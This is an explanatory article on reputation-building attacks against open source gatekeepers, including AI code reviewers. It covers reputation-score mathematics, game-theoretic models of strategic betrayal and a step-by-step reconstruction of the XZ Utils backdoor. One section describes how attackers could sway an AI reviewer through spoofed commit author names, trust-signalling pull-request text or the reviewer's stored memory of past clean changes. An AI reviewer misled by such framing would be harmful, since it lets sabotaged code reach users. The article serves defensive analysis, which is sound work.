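# Reputation-building attacks against automated gatekeepers and AI reviewers

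## What is a reputation-building attack, and what is an automated gatekeeper?

In a reputation-building attack, the attacker behaves well, or appears to, until a gatekeeper trusts them, and then uses that trust to get something harmful through. A gatekeeper is any person, rule or program that decides whether to let in a contribution, a software package or an account. Online marketplaces have long had sellers who collect good ratings on small sales and then cheat on a large one. The same pattern threatens open source software, which anyone may read, copy and reuse, and which many projects let strangers help write. The best-known open source example is XZ Utils, a compression tool whose trusted co-maintainer hid a backdoor in its 2024 releases.

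Reputation is the record of past conduct, or a score computed from it, that a gatekeeper uses to predict future conduct. The attacker exploits this prediction. Anyone who knows that a good record brings lighter scrutiny has a reason to produce one.

Instead of building a reputation, an attacker can pay the owner of a trusted project or account to hand it over, or hijack an account that others already trust. Either can lead to the same malicious release as a reputation-building attack, but the traces differ. The victim of a hijacking may notice and complain, and a sale transfers control on a particular date. An attacker who earned the trust is the same person as before, using the same account in the usual way, so a gatekeeper has no such event to look for. Bought and stolen accounts are a related problem with their own defences.

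Reputation-building attacks rely on trust that is either earned or manufactured. Earned trust comes from real, useful contributions. Motive is not part of this definition because a contributor who planned the betrayal from the start and one who turned later can have identical records. Manufactured trust comes from false signals, such as fake endorsements, bought stars (public bookmarks for projects that users like) or empty activity. It often involves Sybil identities, multiple accounts that look independent but belong to one party.

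Attackers can also manipulate their own reputation record. In a value imbalance attack, the attacker earns reputation through low-stakes acts and then uses it for a high-stakes one. For example, they might submit fifty spelling corrections and then a change to the code that checks passwords. In an on-off attack, the attacker alternates good and bad conduct to keep their reputation score acceptable. In whitewashing, the attacker drops an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one, which is easy wherever accounts are free.

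### How a change reaches users

Almost anyone can propose a change to a typical open source project, but only a few people, the maintainers, can accept it. They can usually publish the project's releases too. On GitHub, which hosts a large share of open source projects, an outside contributor normally proposes a change by copying the code, editing the copy and opening a pull request, which submits the change for review with a title and description.

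Automated tests then run on the proposal, a step programmers call continuous integration. At curl, for example, a widely used tool for moving data across networks, nobody spends time on a pull request until it passes all 200 test jobs (Chiang 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, citing the curl author's blog). Passing the tests shows that the code still does what the project expects, but it is weak evidence about whether the code also does something else. A reviewer has to judge that by reading the change, and may ask for corrections. If the reviewer is satisfied, a maintainer merges the change into the official code. Users get it only with the next release, which other projects and companies download, often automatically, as part of their own software.

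That last step is why one accepted change can matter so much. Open source code runs in phones, cars and cloud systems, according to an article for the Association for Computing Machinery summarised in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). The AI SDK, Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, is downloaded more than 20 million times a week, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). That figure overstates the number of users, since build machines download the same package repeatedly, but the reach is still very large. Repairing a flaw takes longer than spreading it, because an application made of many open source components needs a patch and a new release of each one, in sequence (Zorz, 2026).

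Reputation affects this process mainly at review. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, cite earlier research showing that acceptance depends not only on technical correctness but also on the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and responsiveness during review. A maintainer who has merged twenty sound changes from someone has good reason to read the twenty-first more quickly, and the attacker builds a reputation to exploit that quicker reading.

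### Maintainers, fixed rules and AI reviewers

The traditional gatekeeper is a human maintainer, who can consider anything, including the code, the author's manner and a hunch. Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of popular GitHub projects had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value contributions generated by AI, and read the discussions. Of the pull requests that were closed, maintainers had closed 90% themselves. In 439 cases they gave no reason, and in 82 they relied on the author's profile, for instance a new account that had opened several pull requests in a short time.

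A fixed rule gives the same result whenever the same conditions hold. Since April 2021, GitHub (2021) has required a maintainer's approval before automated jobs run on a pull request from a first-time contributor, because those jobs execute the contributor's code on machines that serve the project. Projects can now configure this requirement, and GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises the approver to inspect the proposed changes first, especially changes to the files that define the jobs. This rule depends on who the author is, while others depend on what the change contains. For example, a setting described in GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) stops a merge until a scan for leaked passwords and keys has finished and no alert remains open. Developers with bypass permission are exempt from the block, so standing matters under this rule too.

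Projects can combine such rules. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, describes a queue of around 150 open pull requests, many written by agents. AutoGPT sets conditions that don't depend on the author's history. It requires a completed template, a minimum level of test coverage, and a signed contributor agreement, which Tindle values because signing needs a browser login that agents handle badly.

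The newest gatekeeper is the AI reviewer, a language-model agent that reads a proposed change and recommends or decides whether to approve it. Commercial examples include CodeRabbit and GitHub's Copilot code review, for which GitHub (2026) announced a new default effort level. Some projects go further and run what MacManus calls a software factory, in which a team of agents sorts incoming pull requests, reproduces the reported bug, writes a fix and reviews it, then hands the result to a human to merge. The AI reviewer recommends and a person still decides, but a person who sees only work that agents have already approved may not add much scrutiny.

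Plain rules are still far more common than AI reviewers for closing slop pull requests. Bots flagged or closed 119 of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, and the AI reviewer CodeRabbit accounted for two of those (1.7%). This figure does not measure how many projects use AI reviewers to comment on ordinary changes.

### How reputation reaches an AI reviewer

A model given only the changed lines of code would have no access to the author's reputation. In practice, reputation can affect a review's outcome in three ways, and all three may affect an AI reviewer at once.

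One way reputation can affect review is through a rule outside the model that decides how much review an author gets. A project might send every newcomer's change to a slow, thorough AI review and give established contributors a quick review or none. Even if the model assesses each change it receives on its merits, the author's record has already determined how thorough the review will be. Rules that sort by author are in use. At Transformers, a popular machine-learning library maintained by Hugging Face, Raskin and colleagues found a bot that flags pull requests based on the author's profile. Its listed reasons include a new account and an unusual burst of copied projects.

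An AI reviewer may also infer reputation from the text submitted with the code, such as the pull request's title and description, the author's name, and remarks that someone trustworthy wrote or approved the change. This text is called the change's framing, and much of it is unverified. Each commit, the unit in which programmers save and submit edits, carries an author name, and GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) explains that anyone with write access to a repository can set that name to anything. An intruder in a minor account could therefore make commits appear to come from a trusted maintainer. GitHub now records the authenticated account that sent each commit, and projects can block commits whose stated committer does not match it. An AI reviewer that trusts the author name without checking it is vulnerable even to an attacker who has built no reputation.

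The remaining route is memory that the reviewer keeps between reviews. An AI reviewer might store a note that an author's last ten changes were clean and well tested, and read that note when the eleventh arrives. The note may be accurate, but it makes the attacker's good conduct in the first stage an input to the decision in the second.

These routes need different fixes. Hiding the author's name from the model removes part of the text it reads, but does not affect a rule that has already sent the change to a lighter review.

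### Why automated gates spread in 2025 and 2026

The effort of writing a change used to filter contributions. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf, who directs the company's open source programs, recalls that contributors in the mailing list era had to learn a project's customs and format a patch correctly before anyone would look at it. This also kept out many capable people. AI tools can now produce a pull request in seconds, but a person still takes about as long to read one as before.

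The growth is clear but hard to measure well. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month across GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026, Wolf writes in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, and that counts only the accepted ones. Among the 10,000 popular projects that Raskin and colleagues searched, pull requests marked as slop rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those supplied some 42% of the total. The search found only pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled with words such as "slop", so the true number is higher, and part of the rise may reflect wider use of the word. Respondents to an October 2026 survey considered 25% of incoming pull requests to be AI slop, a much larger share than the search found, according to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey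 Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. The problem is worst in large projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern, as Zorz (2026) reports from the same survey in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

Vulnerability reports have also multiplied. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. Each report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after the share that proved genuine fell from over 15% to under 5%.

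GitHub responded with a series of controls over who may open pull requests. In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators, meaning people with write access. In June it added a cap on how many pull requests anyone without write access may have open at once. Drafts do not count towards the cap, but pull requests that an AI agent opens for a person do. Maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list, which lifts the cap without giving them write access. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) extended the cap to all of an organisation's projects together. On 28 October, Chiang reports, GitHub let projects replace the hand-kept bypass list with a computed reputation, which exempts people from the cap automatically once their account reaches a set age or they have had a set number of pull requests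 merged in the project.

### Volume and trust are separate problems

Chiang argues that these limits address the problem of volume but not the problem of trust. The slop data support this distinction. The typical author in Raskin and colleagues' collection had opened a single slop pull request, and projects merged only 11 of the 1,786. Maintainers gave suspected malice as a reason in three cases. The slop is poor work from near-strangers that projects mostly reject within hours, whereas a reputation-building attacker has a long history with the project and sends good work that gets merged.

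Chiang believes that most malicious releases come from accounts that are already trusted, and cites the XZ backdoor and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages, as examples. Two cases cannot show that this is the usual route, and they differ in that the XZ attacker earned the trust while Shai-Hulud spread with stolen credentials. But a cap on strangers' pull requests would not have stopped either attack, and Chiang worries that projects will treat such caps as a security measure anyway.

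Other measures target trust itself. Trust decay is any rule that makes evidence of good conduct count for less as it ages. Some projects ask existing members to vouch for newcomers, for example through the experimental tool Vouch. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made a piece of software, from what source and by what process. An anomaly signal is a measurable departure from how a contributor, account or project normally behaves.

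Wolf presents GitHub's automatic exemptions as a way to spare maintainers from curating lists by hand. They seem reasonable for sorting a crowded queue, since someone with several merged changes is probably not sending slop. They are much weaker as evidence of good intent, because an account ages without any effort from its owner and the first stage of a reputation-building attack produces merged pull requests.

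## Why can a good record fail to predict the next act?

GitHub's automatic exemptions are based on a very simple reputation score, the number of merged pull requests. Auction sites such as eBay were using similar scores by the late 1990s, and researchers soon tried to give them a statistical basis. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a score simple enough to calculate by hand. A short calculation shows where a good record stops being a good predictor of the next act.

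### What the score estimates

For a contributor with r good acts and s bad ones on record, the beta score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The score estimates the chance that the contributor's next act will be good. The calculation treats each act like a toss of a bent coin, with the same unknown chance p of being good every time. Before the first act, every value of p from 0 to 1 is assumed to be equally likely. After r good acts and s bad ones, a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1 describes how plausible each value of p is. The score is the average of that distribution.

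In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 8/10. A newcomer with no record gets 1/2. One good act raises that to 2/3, so a single success doesn't count as certainty.

The curve also narrows as evidence comes in, so a long clean record raises the estimate and reduces its uncertainty. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, uses the same mathematics and measures the remaining uncertainty as 2/(r + s + 2), which is 1 for a newcomer and less than 0.04 after fifty acts.

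All of this assumes that p, the chance of a good act, stays fixed. The basic formula ignores the order of events, so fifty good acts followed by a bad one score the same as a bad one followed by fifty good. That is correct for a coin, whose chance of heads doesn't change. But a contributor may behave well early on in order to be trusted with more later. If conduct follows a strategy, the chance of a good act depends on what is at stake and how closely the gatekeeper is looking, so there is no single p to estimate from the record. Jøsang and Ismail's optional forgetting factor allows for change by giving older feedback less weight, but a contributor whose conduct drifts is a different problem from one who chooses when to misbehave.

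*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how strategy can produce a misleading record. It re-examines a puzzle about a chain store that faces a series of would-be competitors, one town after another. If everyone knows that a price war costs the store more than sharing the market, the store has no reason to fight in the last town and, reasoning backwards, no reason to fight in any earlier one. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the store's owners prefer fighting, even owners who hate price wars will start a few early on to keep that belief alive. Anyone who inferred from those early fights that the owners were aggressive by nature would wrongly predict a fight in the last town.

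Trust between people usually includes a judgement about motives. In *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2025) define trust as the perceived probability that someone will act as expected, but they add that it also involves assuming good intentions, which goes beyond calculating predictability. The beta score supplies only the probability, so good intentions remain an assumption however long the record gets.

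### Fifty good fixes and one bad change

Suppose a contributor makes fifty harmless corrections to a project's documentation. With r = 50 and s = 0, the score is 51/52, or 0.98. The contributor then submits a change to the login code that lets outsiders in. When someone eventually finds the flaw, s becomes 1 and the score falls to 51/53, or 0.96.

An honest newcomer with twenty-four clean corrections would also score 0.96 (25/26). Another fifty-one corrections would return the saboteur to the old score, since 102/104 equals 51/52. No sensible maintainer would judge the saboteur this way, but an automated gate that uses only the score would. If its threshold were 0.95, it would still approve the saboteur's next change.

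The score ignored what was at stake both before and after the attack. Before the attack, 0.98 was a reasonable forecast for a fifty-first documentation fix but nearly meaningless for login code, which this contributor had never touched. Putra, Dedeoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems*, describe trust as specific to a context and say that it generally cannot be transferred to another without careful recalculation. A gate that kept a separate score for login code would have started this contributor at 1/2. That score would rest on little evidence, though, because few people in any project ever work on login code. Most honest contributors would also sit at 1/2, so the score would hardly help to tell anyone apart.

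After the attack, the formula counted a deliberate security hole as one bad act, the same as a broken link. Jøsang and Ismail's full system can correct for this by weighting feedback by the value of the transaction, so that a trader can't build a high rating out of trivial sales. If the login change counts as fifty acts, the saboteur's score falls to 51/102, the same as a newcomer's. If each documentation fix counts as only a tenth of an act, the fifty fixes give the saboteur a score of 6/7, or 0.86, before the attack.

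Gaur and Sharma (2011), in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, designed a marketplace score on this principle, with rewards and penalties proportional to the size of each sale. They argue that it cancels any benefit from a value imbalance attack. That claim is too strong, because the larger penalty arrives after the buyer has lost the money and matters only to a seller who wants to keep trading. The weighting does help by making it slower to earn a high score from small sales. But a pull request has no price to indicate how much is at stake. A one-line change to a build script can do more damage than a thousand lines of new features, so a gatekeeper that weights changes by their stakes has to estimate those stakes first, and can get them wrong.

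Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The sale fell through because the buyer became suspicious, though nothing in the ratings had suggested fraud. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one fraudulent deal.

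### How people cheat reputation systems

The painting sellers combined at least two techniques, and researchers have catalogued many more. The most useful catalogue is still *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009), which mainly covers peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers deal with each other directly. Names for the techniques vary from paper to paper, so one research group may use "oscillation" for what another calls an "on-off attack". *Reusable Defense Components for Online Reputation Systems* also criticizes this inconsistency.

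Some attacks put false information into the record. In ballot-stuffing, colluders praise one another. For example, five accounts might approve each other's changes in a few tiny projects until all five look like experienced contributors. Requiring proof of a transaction stops praise for transactions that never happened, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that colluders can carry out real transactions with each other, as users of the file-sharing network Maze did. A gatekeeper can look for groups whose members deal almost exclusively with each other, but finding such groups in a large network is computationally hard in general, so the methods in use are approximate. These methods do even worse when colluders divide up the work, because two accounts in the same scheme may have no visible contact.

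Slander does the reverse. If two contributors are candidates for maintainer, the friends of one might report the other's sound changes as spam. The damage depends on how strongly the score reacts to complaints, and Hoffman and colleagues see no safe setting. A score that reacts strongly punishes real misconduct quickly but lets a small group ruin an honest person's reputation, and weakening the reaction to protect that person gives real offenders more time.

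Prost's design is meant to avoid this by requiring critics to stake some of their own reputation, which they lose if the criticism proves unfounded. In simulations on synthetic data, the system rarely settled criticisms either way, because the necessary evidence was seldom available. Open source projects would probably have the same problem, since deciding whether a complaint about a contributor is fair can take as long as reviewing the code.

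Whitewashing means abandoning a bad record, rather than altering it, and starting again under a new identity. For example, the owner of an account banned for spam may return the next day under another name. Hoffman and colleagues note that systems that count only bad acts are especially exposed, because a newcomer's blank record looks the same as a veteran's clean one. The beta score separates the two by giving newcomers 1/2 and well-behaved veterans a score near 1. But it is so lenient that the saboteur in the worked example wouldn't benefit from a new identity, which would lower their score from 0.96 to 0.5. Starting again improves the score only for someone with more bad acts than good.

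In Prost's account, reputation should be easier to lose than to earn, but a harsher loss gives the owner more reason to abandon the damaged identity and start a new one. A system can penalize bad behavior harshly and still discourage this only if a new identity is worth less than the damaged one.

The attacks most relevant here need no false information and no change of name. In an on-off attack, a contributor might slip in one harmful change after every twenty good ones. The beta score then settles at about 0.95 for as long as the contributor keeps to that ratio. Groups can do this in shifts, with some accounts rebuilding their reputations while others misbehave.

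Tracking reputation can contain on-off attacks under some conditions. Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues (2018), in *ReDS*, simulated networks in which computers find files by passing requests along a chain, and malicious machines misdirect only some requests to protect their scores. Tracking reputation kept their attack rate too low to be effective. It worked because each request travels by several routes at once, so the sender can soon see which routes gave the right answer, and because one misdirected request does little harm. Neither condition holds for a software project, where a hidden flaw may go unnoticed for months and an attacker may need only one.

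The remaining case is the sudden exit, where the attacker behaves well, betrays once on a large scale and never comes back. A maintainer with years of good releases might publish one that steals users' passwords, then never log in again. Lowering the maintainer's score afterwards has no effect on them because they no longer need it. Hoffman and colleagues call participants who build up a good reputation before exploiting it "traitors". They explain that scores are slow to catch traitors when old and new conduct count equally, because a long good history outweighs recent bad conduct.

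Some designs worsen this problem by deliberately giving older observations more weight than recent ones. CORE, a 2002 system for mobile networks that the survey examines, did this so that an occasional lapse would barely affect the score. That works for a phone with a patchy signal, but if the same weighting were applied to people with commit rights, it would favour whoever had waited longest before misbehaving.

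### Why an enemy does honest work

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) explains why someone with hostile aims would spend time being useful. In the theory, a person repeatedly relies on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who wants the same outcome, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The person can judge the adviser only by whether past advice turned out to be true. An enemy who lies gains once and loses all credibility when the lie is discovered. Because some decisions matter more than others, the enemy does best by telling the truth while little is at stake and lying once the stakes are high enough.

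A good record doesn't help distinguish attackers from honest contributors if both would produce the same one. Suppose one contributor in a hundred is an attacker, and attackers submit the same harmless documentation fixes as everyone else. After fifty fixes from one account, the chance that it belongs to an attacker is still one in a hundred, but its beta reputation score has risen from 0.5 to 0.98.

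If the contributor has also passed up a real opportunity to do damage, one that half of all attackers would have taken, the chance that they are an attacker falls to about one in two hundred. Good conduct is evidence of good intent only to the extent that an attacker would have behaved differently. An attacker would correct spelling too, so those corrections don't show good intent. Passing up a real opportunity to do damage rules out only the attackers who would have taken it.

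The arithmetic slightly understates the value of a good record as evidence. Fifty useful fixes take time, and impatient attackers will not bother, so the share of attackers is probably lower among people with long records than among newcomers, though nobody knows by how much. Sobel also offers the theory partly as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, since reliable service, such as the fifty documentation corrections the project received in the example, has value even when the provider's motives are unclear.

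Later work in the same line keeps the same basic pattern, which Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on. Their own model concerns a spy who is a known adversary but may or may not have a secret source of information. The spy leaves the information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target grows careless and acts on its own secrets more openly. Because this restraint is part of the attack, the target can learn very little from the absence of hostile acts.

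### When betrayal pays

Sobel's enemy can destroy a reputation only once, so it has to choose when. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies the same choice in war and diplomacy. Using a double agent, a broken code or a secret weapon to surprise an opponent risks revealing that resource. Its holder has to decide whether to risk it now or keep it for a more important event that may come later.

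In Axelrod's model, the holder's best policy is to do nothing while the stakes are below a certain threshold and to act the first time they reach it. Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game in which higher rolls pay more and waiting costs money. On average, a player who accepts the first roll makes $7, one who waits for a three or better makes $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. The best threshold depends on how much waiting costs.

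Axelrod and Iliev (2014) later adapted the model to attacks on computer networks and included insiders among the resources an attacker might hold. Waiting is risky there too, since the target may discover a double agent who waits too long. Axelrod and Iliev take the attacker's point of view, but they note that a defender can use the same results to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attack becomes likely.

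The threshold explains why a quiet history is weak evidence for a gatekeeper. A waiting attacker behaves like an honest contributor on every occasion except the one with the most at stake. Axelrod warned in his 1979 paper that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also suggested that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. This fits an automated gate, which will tend to rely more on a contributor's history when it can read more of it.

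Axelrod's model takes the stakes as given, like rolls of a die, but in open source an attacker can influence them by choosing which project to join and which part of it to work on. The project can also influence them by deciding how much any one account can do.

The defender's lesson follows from both theories: the gain from betrayal has to stay below the value of keeping the reputation. Write G for what a contributor would gain from betrayal, V for what a good reputation is worth to them, and d for the chance that the betrayal comes to light and costs them that reputation. Betrayal does not pay as long as

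G < d × V.

For most maintainers V is large, because their standing in a project may be tied to their job, professional name and friendships. For someone who built the account only to exploit it, V is just the value of a later chance to do so. A gatekeeper can't raise V much for this person by granting more privileges, because the privileges that make the account worth keeping also increase the gain from betrayal.

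Limiting G is more promising. In a note on treaties, Axelrod observes that negotiators can sometimes arrange the stages of an agreement so that the stakes are roughly the same at each one, as in a staged troop withdrawal. Neither side then reaches a point where breaking the treaty is suddenly worth it. A software project could similarly ensure that no single approval gives a contributor much more power than the one before. It cannot make the stakes equal, since a release that reaches millions of machines will always matter more than a spelling correction, but it can refuse to count such corrections towards control of the release.

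Axelrod argued that something has to be trusted even when the stakes are high. He was replying to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who had suggested that once the stakes are high enough, it may seem that nothing should be. Somebody must be able to publish the release, so the practical question is how much one person's good record should authorise.

### What free identities cost honest newcomers

V also depends on how easily a person can replace a ruined reputation. If new identities are free, someone who abandons a ruined one is only as badly off as any newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (working paper 1999, journal article 2001) that a community with free identities therefore has to treat newcomers badly.

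In the model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the whole history of every identity, but nobody can tell whether a new identity belongs to a new person.

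When identities are permanent, a mild rule can sustain cooperation. Each player cheats anyone who broke the rule in the last round and cooperates with everyone else. Apart from occasional mistakes, everybody cooperates and earns about 1 per round. The rule fails when identities are free, because a player can cheat and then return in the next round as a newcomer, with whom others will cooperate. In theory, the community could prevent this by threatening to stop cooperating altogether whenever anyone cheats, but a single malicious player or accidental mistake would then end all cooperation.

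A rule that puts newcomers at a disadvantage does hold up. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player is allowed to cheat, at least some of the time. Anyone who drops an identity becomes a newcomer again, so players no longer gain by doing it. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players replaced each round. If a tenth of the players change each round, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring, and if a fifth change, about 11%. The loss grows with turnover because more of the players are newcomers at any moment.

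Friedman and Resnick's main result is that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable rule can sustain noticeably more cooperation than one that penalizes newcomers. Some newcomers are returning offenders, but the rule also penalizes honest ones for as long as nobody can tell the difference.

Newcomers also face distrust outside the model. Sellers on eBay would wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but sent them to established buyers at once. In online trades of Magic cards, the person without a reputation had to send their card first. Friedman and Resnick also cite a news report about an online group for parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the parents over months of correspondence. Afterwards, the group arranged for a coordinator to check that members were parents of premature babies. Many people stopped posting,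 and the suspicion put some newcomers off. Open source projects now place a similar burden on newcomers when they limit how many pull requests a stranger may have open.

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to reduce the harm from identities that are easy to replace. The first is to charge an entry fee for each identity, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would also keep out honest people with little money. The second is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary certifies that each person has only one such identity in a given community, and cryptography keeps even the intermediary from knowing which one it is. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation without making anyone reveal their real name. However, someone must be able to check that each applicant is a separate person, which is the hard part of defending against Sybil identities.

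Dues, the work newcomers must do before a project trusts them, help deter people who want to cheat often and under many names, but they are much less useful against an attacker who needs one name and one success. A reputation-building attacker will willingly write fifty documentation fixes to earn trust. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains only one extra point per meeting, so moderate dues are enough to outweigh the gain. A backdoor in widely used software could be worth far more than the effort of writing fifty fixes, especially now that AI tools have reduced that effort. A project could ask newcomers for more work before trusting them, but honest people would do most of it because they make up most of the newcomers.

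## How did people use earned trust to get into open source projects?

XZ Utils is the best-documented case of someone earning trust in an open source project and then abusing it. Within days of the discovery, Cox (2024) reconstructed the attack from public emails and commits in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Przymus and Durieux (2025) later examined the project's wider record in *Wolves in the Repository*. Lasse Collin had maintained XZ as a volunteer since 2009, largely alone, and many Linux systems depended on its compression code.

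### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan emailed a first patch, or proposed change, to the XZ mailing list. It added a settings file for text editors. A second patch, to fix a problem with building the software, followed a month later. Cox considers these patches and those that soon followed harmless, even in hindsight. Collin merged Jia Tan's first commit on 7 February 2022.

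The complaints began on 22 April that year, when someone signing as Jigar Kumar objected that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May, a Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens sympathised, then urged him to hand over part of the work because "the community desires more". On 29 June, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

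Kumar and Ens were probably Sybil identities, though nobody has proved it. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data, and Kumar and Ens did not return to the XZ list. Cox infers that someone created them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, and says it worked. That is less certain, because Collin had already suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the bluntest emails arrived. Jia Tan's real help may have persuaded him as much as the pressure did.

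Jia Tan's authority then grew in small steps:

- In September 2022, Jia Tan was summarising plans for the next release on the mailing list.
- On 28 October, Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub.
- On 30 November, Collin changed the address for bug reports from his own to one that reached them both.
- By 30 December, Jia Tan could merge changes directly.
- On 18 March 2023, Jia Tan published a release for the first time, by Cox's reckoning.
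- Two days later, Jia Tan redirected the reports from Google's automated bug-finding service to their own address.
- On 19 January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, which brought it under their control.

Collin kept the stakes of each step roughly equal, as Axelrod suggested for treaties. Each step was modest and matched work that Jia Tan was already doing, but together they put one person in charge of the releases, the website and many of the incoming bug reports. Keeping each step small is therefore not enough if nobody tracks how much control one person has gained overall.

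### The harmful releases and their discovery

Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published it the next day in version 5.6.0, whose release files did not match the public source code. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on the targeted Linux systems without logging in. Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, added the release to its development version on 26 February. The next day, Jia Tan started emailing a developer at Fedora, another distribution, to get it included there.

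In late February, a developer proposed a change to another Linux component that Cox believes would have defeated the attack. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew about this proposal and sped up because of it. In early March, testers began to see errors caused by the backdoor, and on 9 March Jia Tan published version 5.6.1, which removed the errors but kept the backdoor.

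On 25 March, someone called Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt the new version, and other previously unknown accounts supported the request. Jansen had contributed a change in June 2023 that the backdoor later relied on. Cox, like Przymus and Durieux, leaves open whether that change was an innocent improvement. Cox is more suspicious of Jansen's return, because the name appears nowhere else on the internet.

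Debian made the update on 27 March. On 28 March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, privately warned Debian and other distributions, and went public the next day. He had found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time, not while reviewing XZ. By then the backdoor had been in circulation for 33 days. It had reached only test and development versions of the distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

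Freund considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought it unlikely because Jia Tan had spent weeks publicly discussing supposed fixes for the errors. That is good evidence against a brief hijacking, but neither Cox nor Przymus and Durieux identify a person, group or government behind the account, and the number of people involved is unknown. The emails and commits do not show whether the attacker planned the backdoor from the first patch. The apparently fake accounts of 2022 suggest a plan by then, if the same party ran them.

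Collin suffered for trusting Jia Tan. Eight days before the discovery, he had proposed listing Jia Tan as a fellow maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox sees no sign that Collin knew of the attack, but GitHub suspended both his and Jia Tan's accounts on 28 March and did not restore Collin's until 2 April. Collin then had to check almost three years of Jia Tan's work.

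### What the project's records show

Przymus and Durieux gathered 1,020 commits, 2,944 recorded events on GitHub and 307 mailing list messages. They read the discussions by hand and used software to sort 91,263 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations. They divide the attack into five phases, each starting with a new kind of activity or with a change that the attack needed:

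1. From October 2021, Jia Tan sent beginners' patches and reviewed other people's code, doing a reasonable job even on difficult changes.
2. From early 2022, the project accepted Jia Tan's commits, and the pressure on Collin began.
3. From December 2022, the project moved to GitHub. Jia Tan set up its organisation there, became the main contributor and took over announcements and releases.
4. From June 2023, the code contained the feature that Hans Jansen had contributed.
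5. From January 2024, Jia Tan added the malicious code.

Only eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious. Measured by lines changed, most of Jia Tan's work was documentation and translation, much of it probably done with automatic tools. This was a large-scale value imbalance attack. Counting lines probably overstates the share of documentation and translation, since translation files are long and a tool can fill them quickly. Jia Tan also wrote and reviewed code and answered users' questions. Even so, low-risk work made up a large part of the record Collin relied on.

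The search for accomplices was less conclusive. The mailing list had 29 earlier users, and eight new people appeared during the second phase. Six of the eight were active only in that period, and two of the newcomers pressed Collin to do more. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts, and a project that suddenly becomes busier will also attract honest newcomers. Most people who joined in after the move to GitHub had accounts from before 2021 with believable histories.

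The two accounts of the attack disagree on some dates, but not in ways that change the order of events. Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious commit to 22 January 2024 and Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, which are one month and three months earlier than Cox's dates. They also say the attack lasted 2.6 years, but their own start and end dates are about two years and five months apart.

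Looking back, Przymus and Durieux see oddities in Jia Tan's activity, such as rapid changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project. Keen, skilled volunteers often show the same patterns, and a maintainer who suspected everyone who showed them would drive away help that a project like XZ badly needs.

### The much quicker takeover of event-stream

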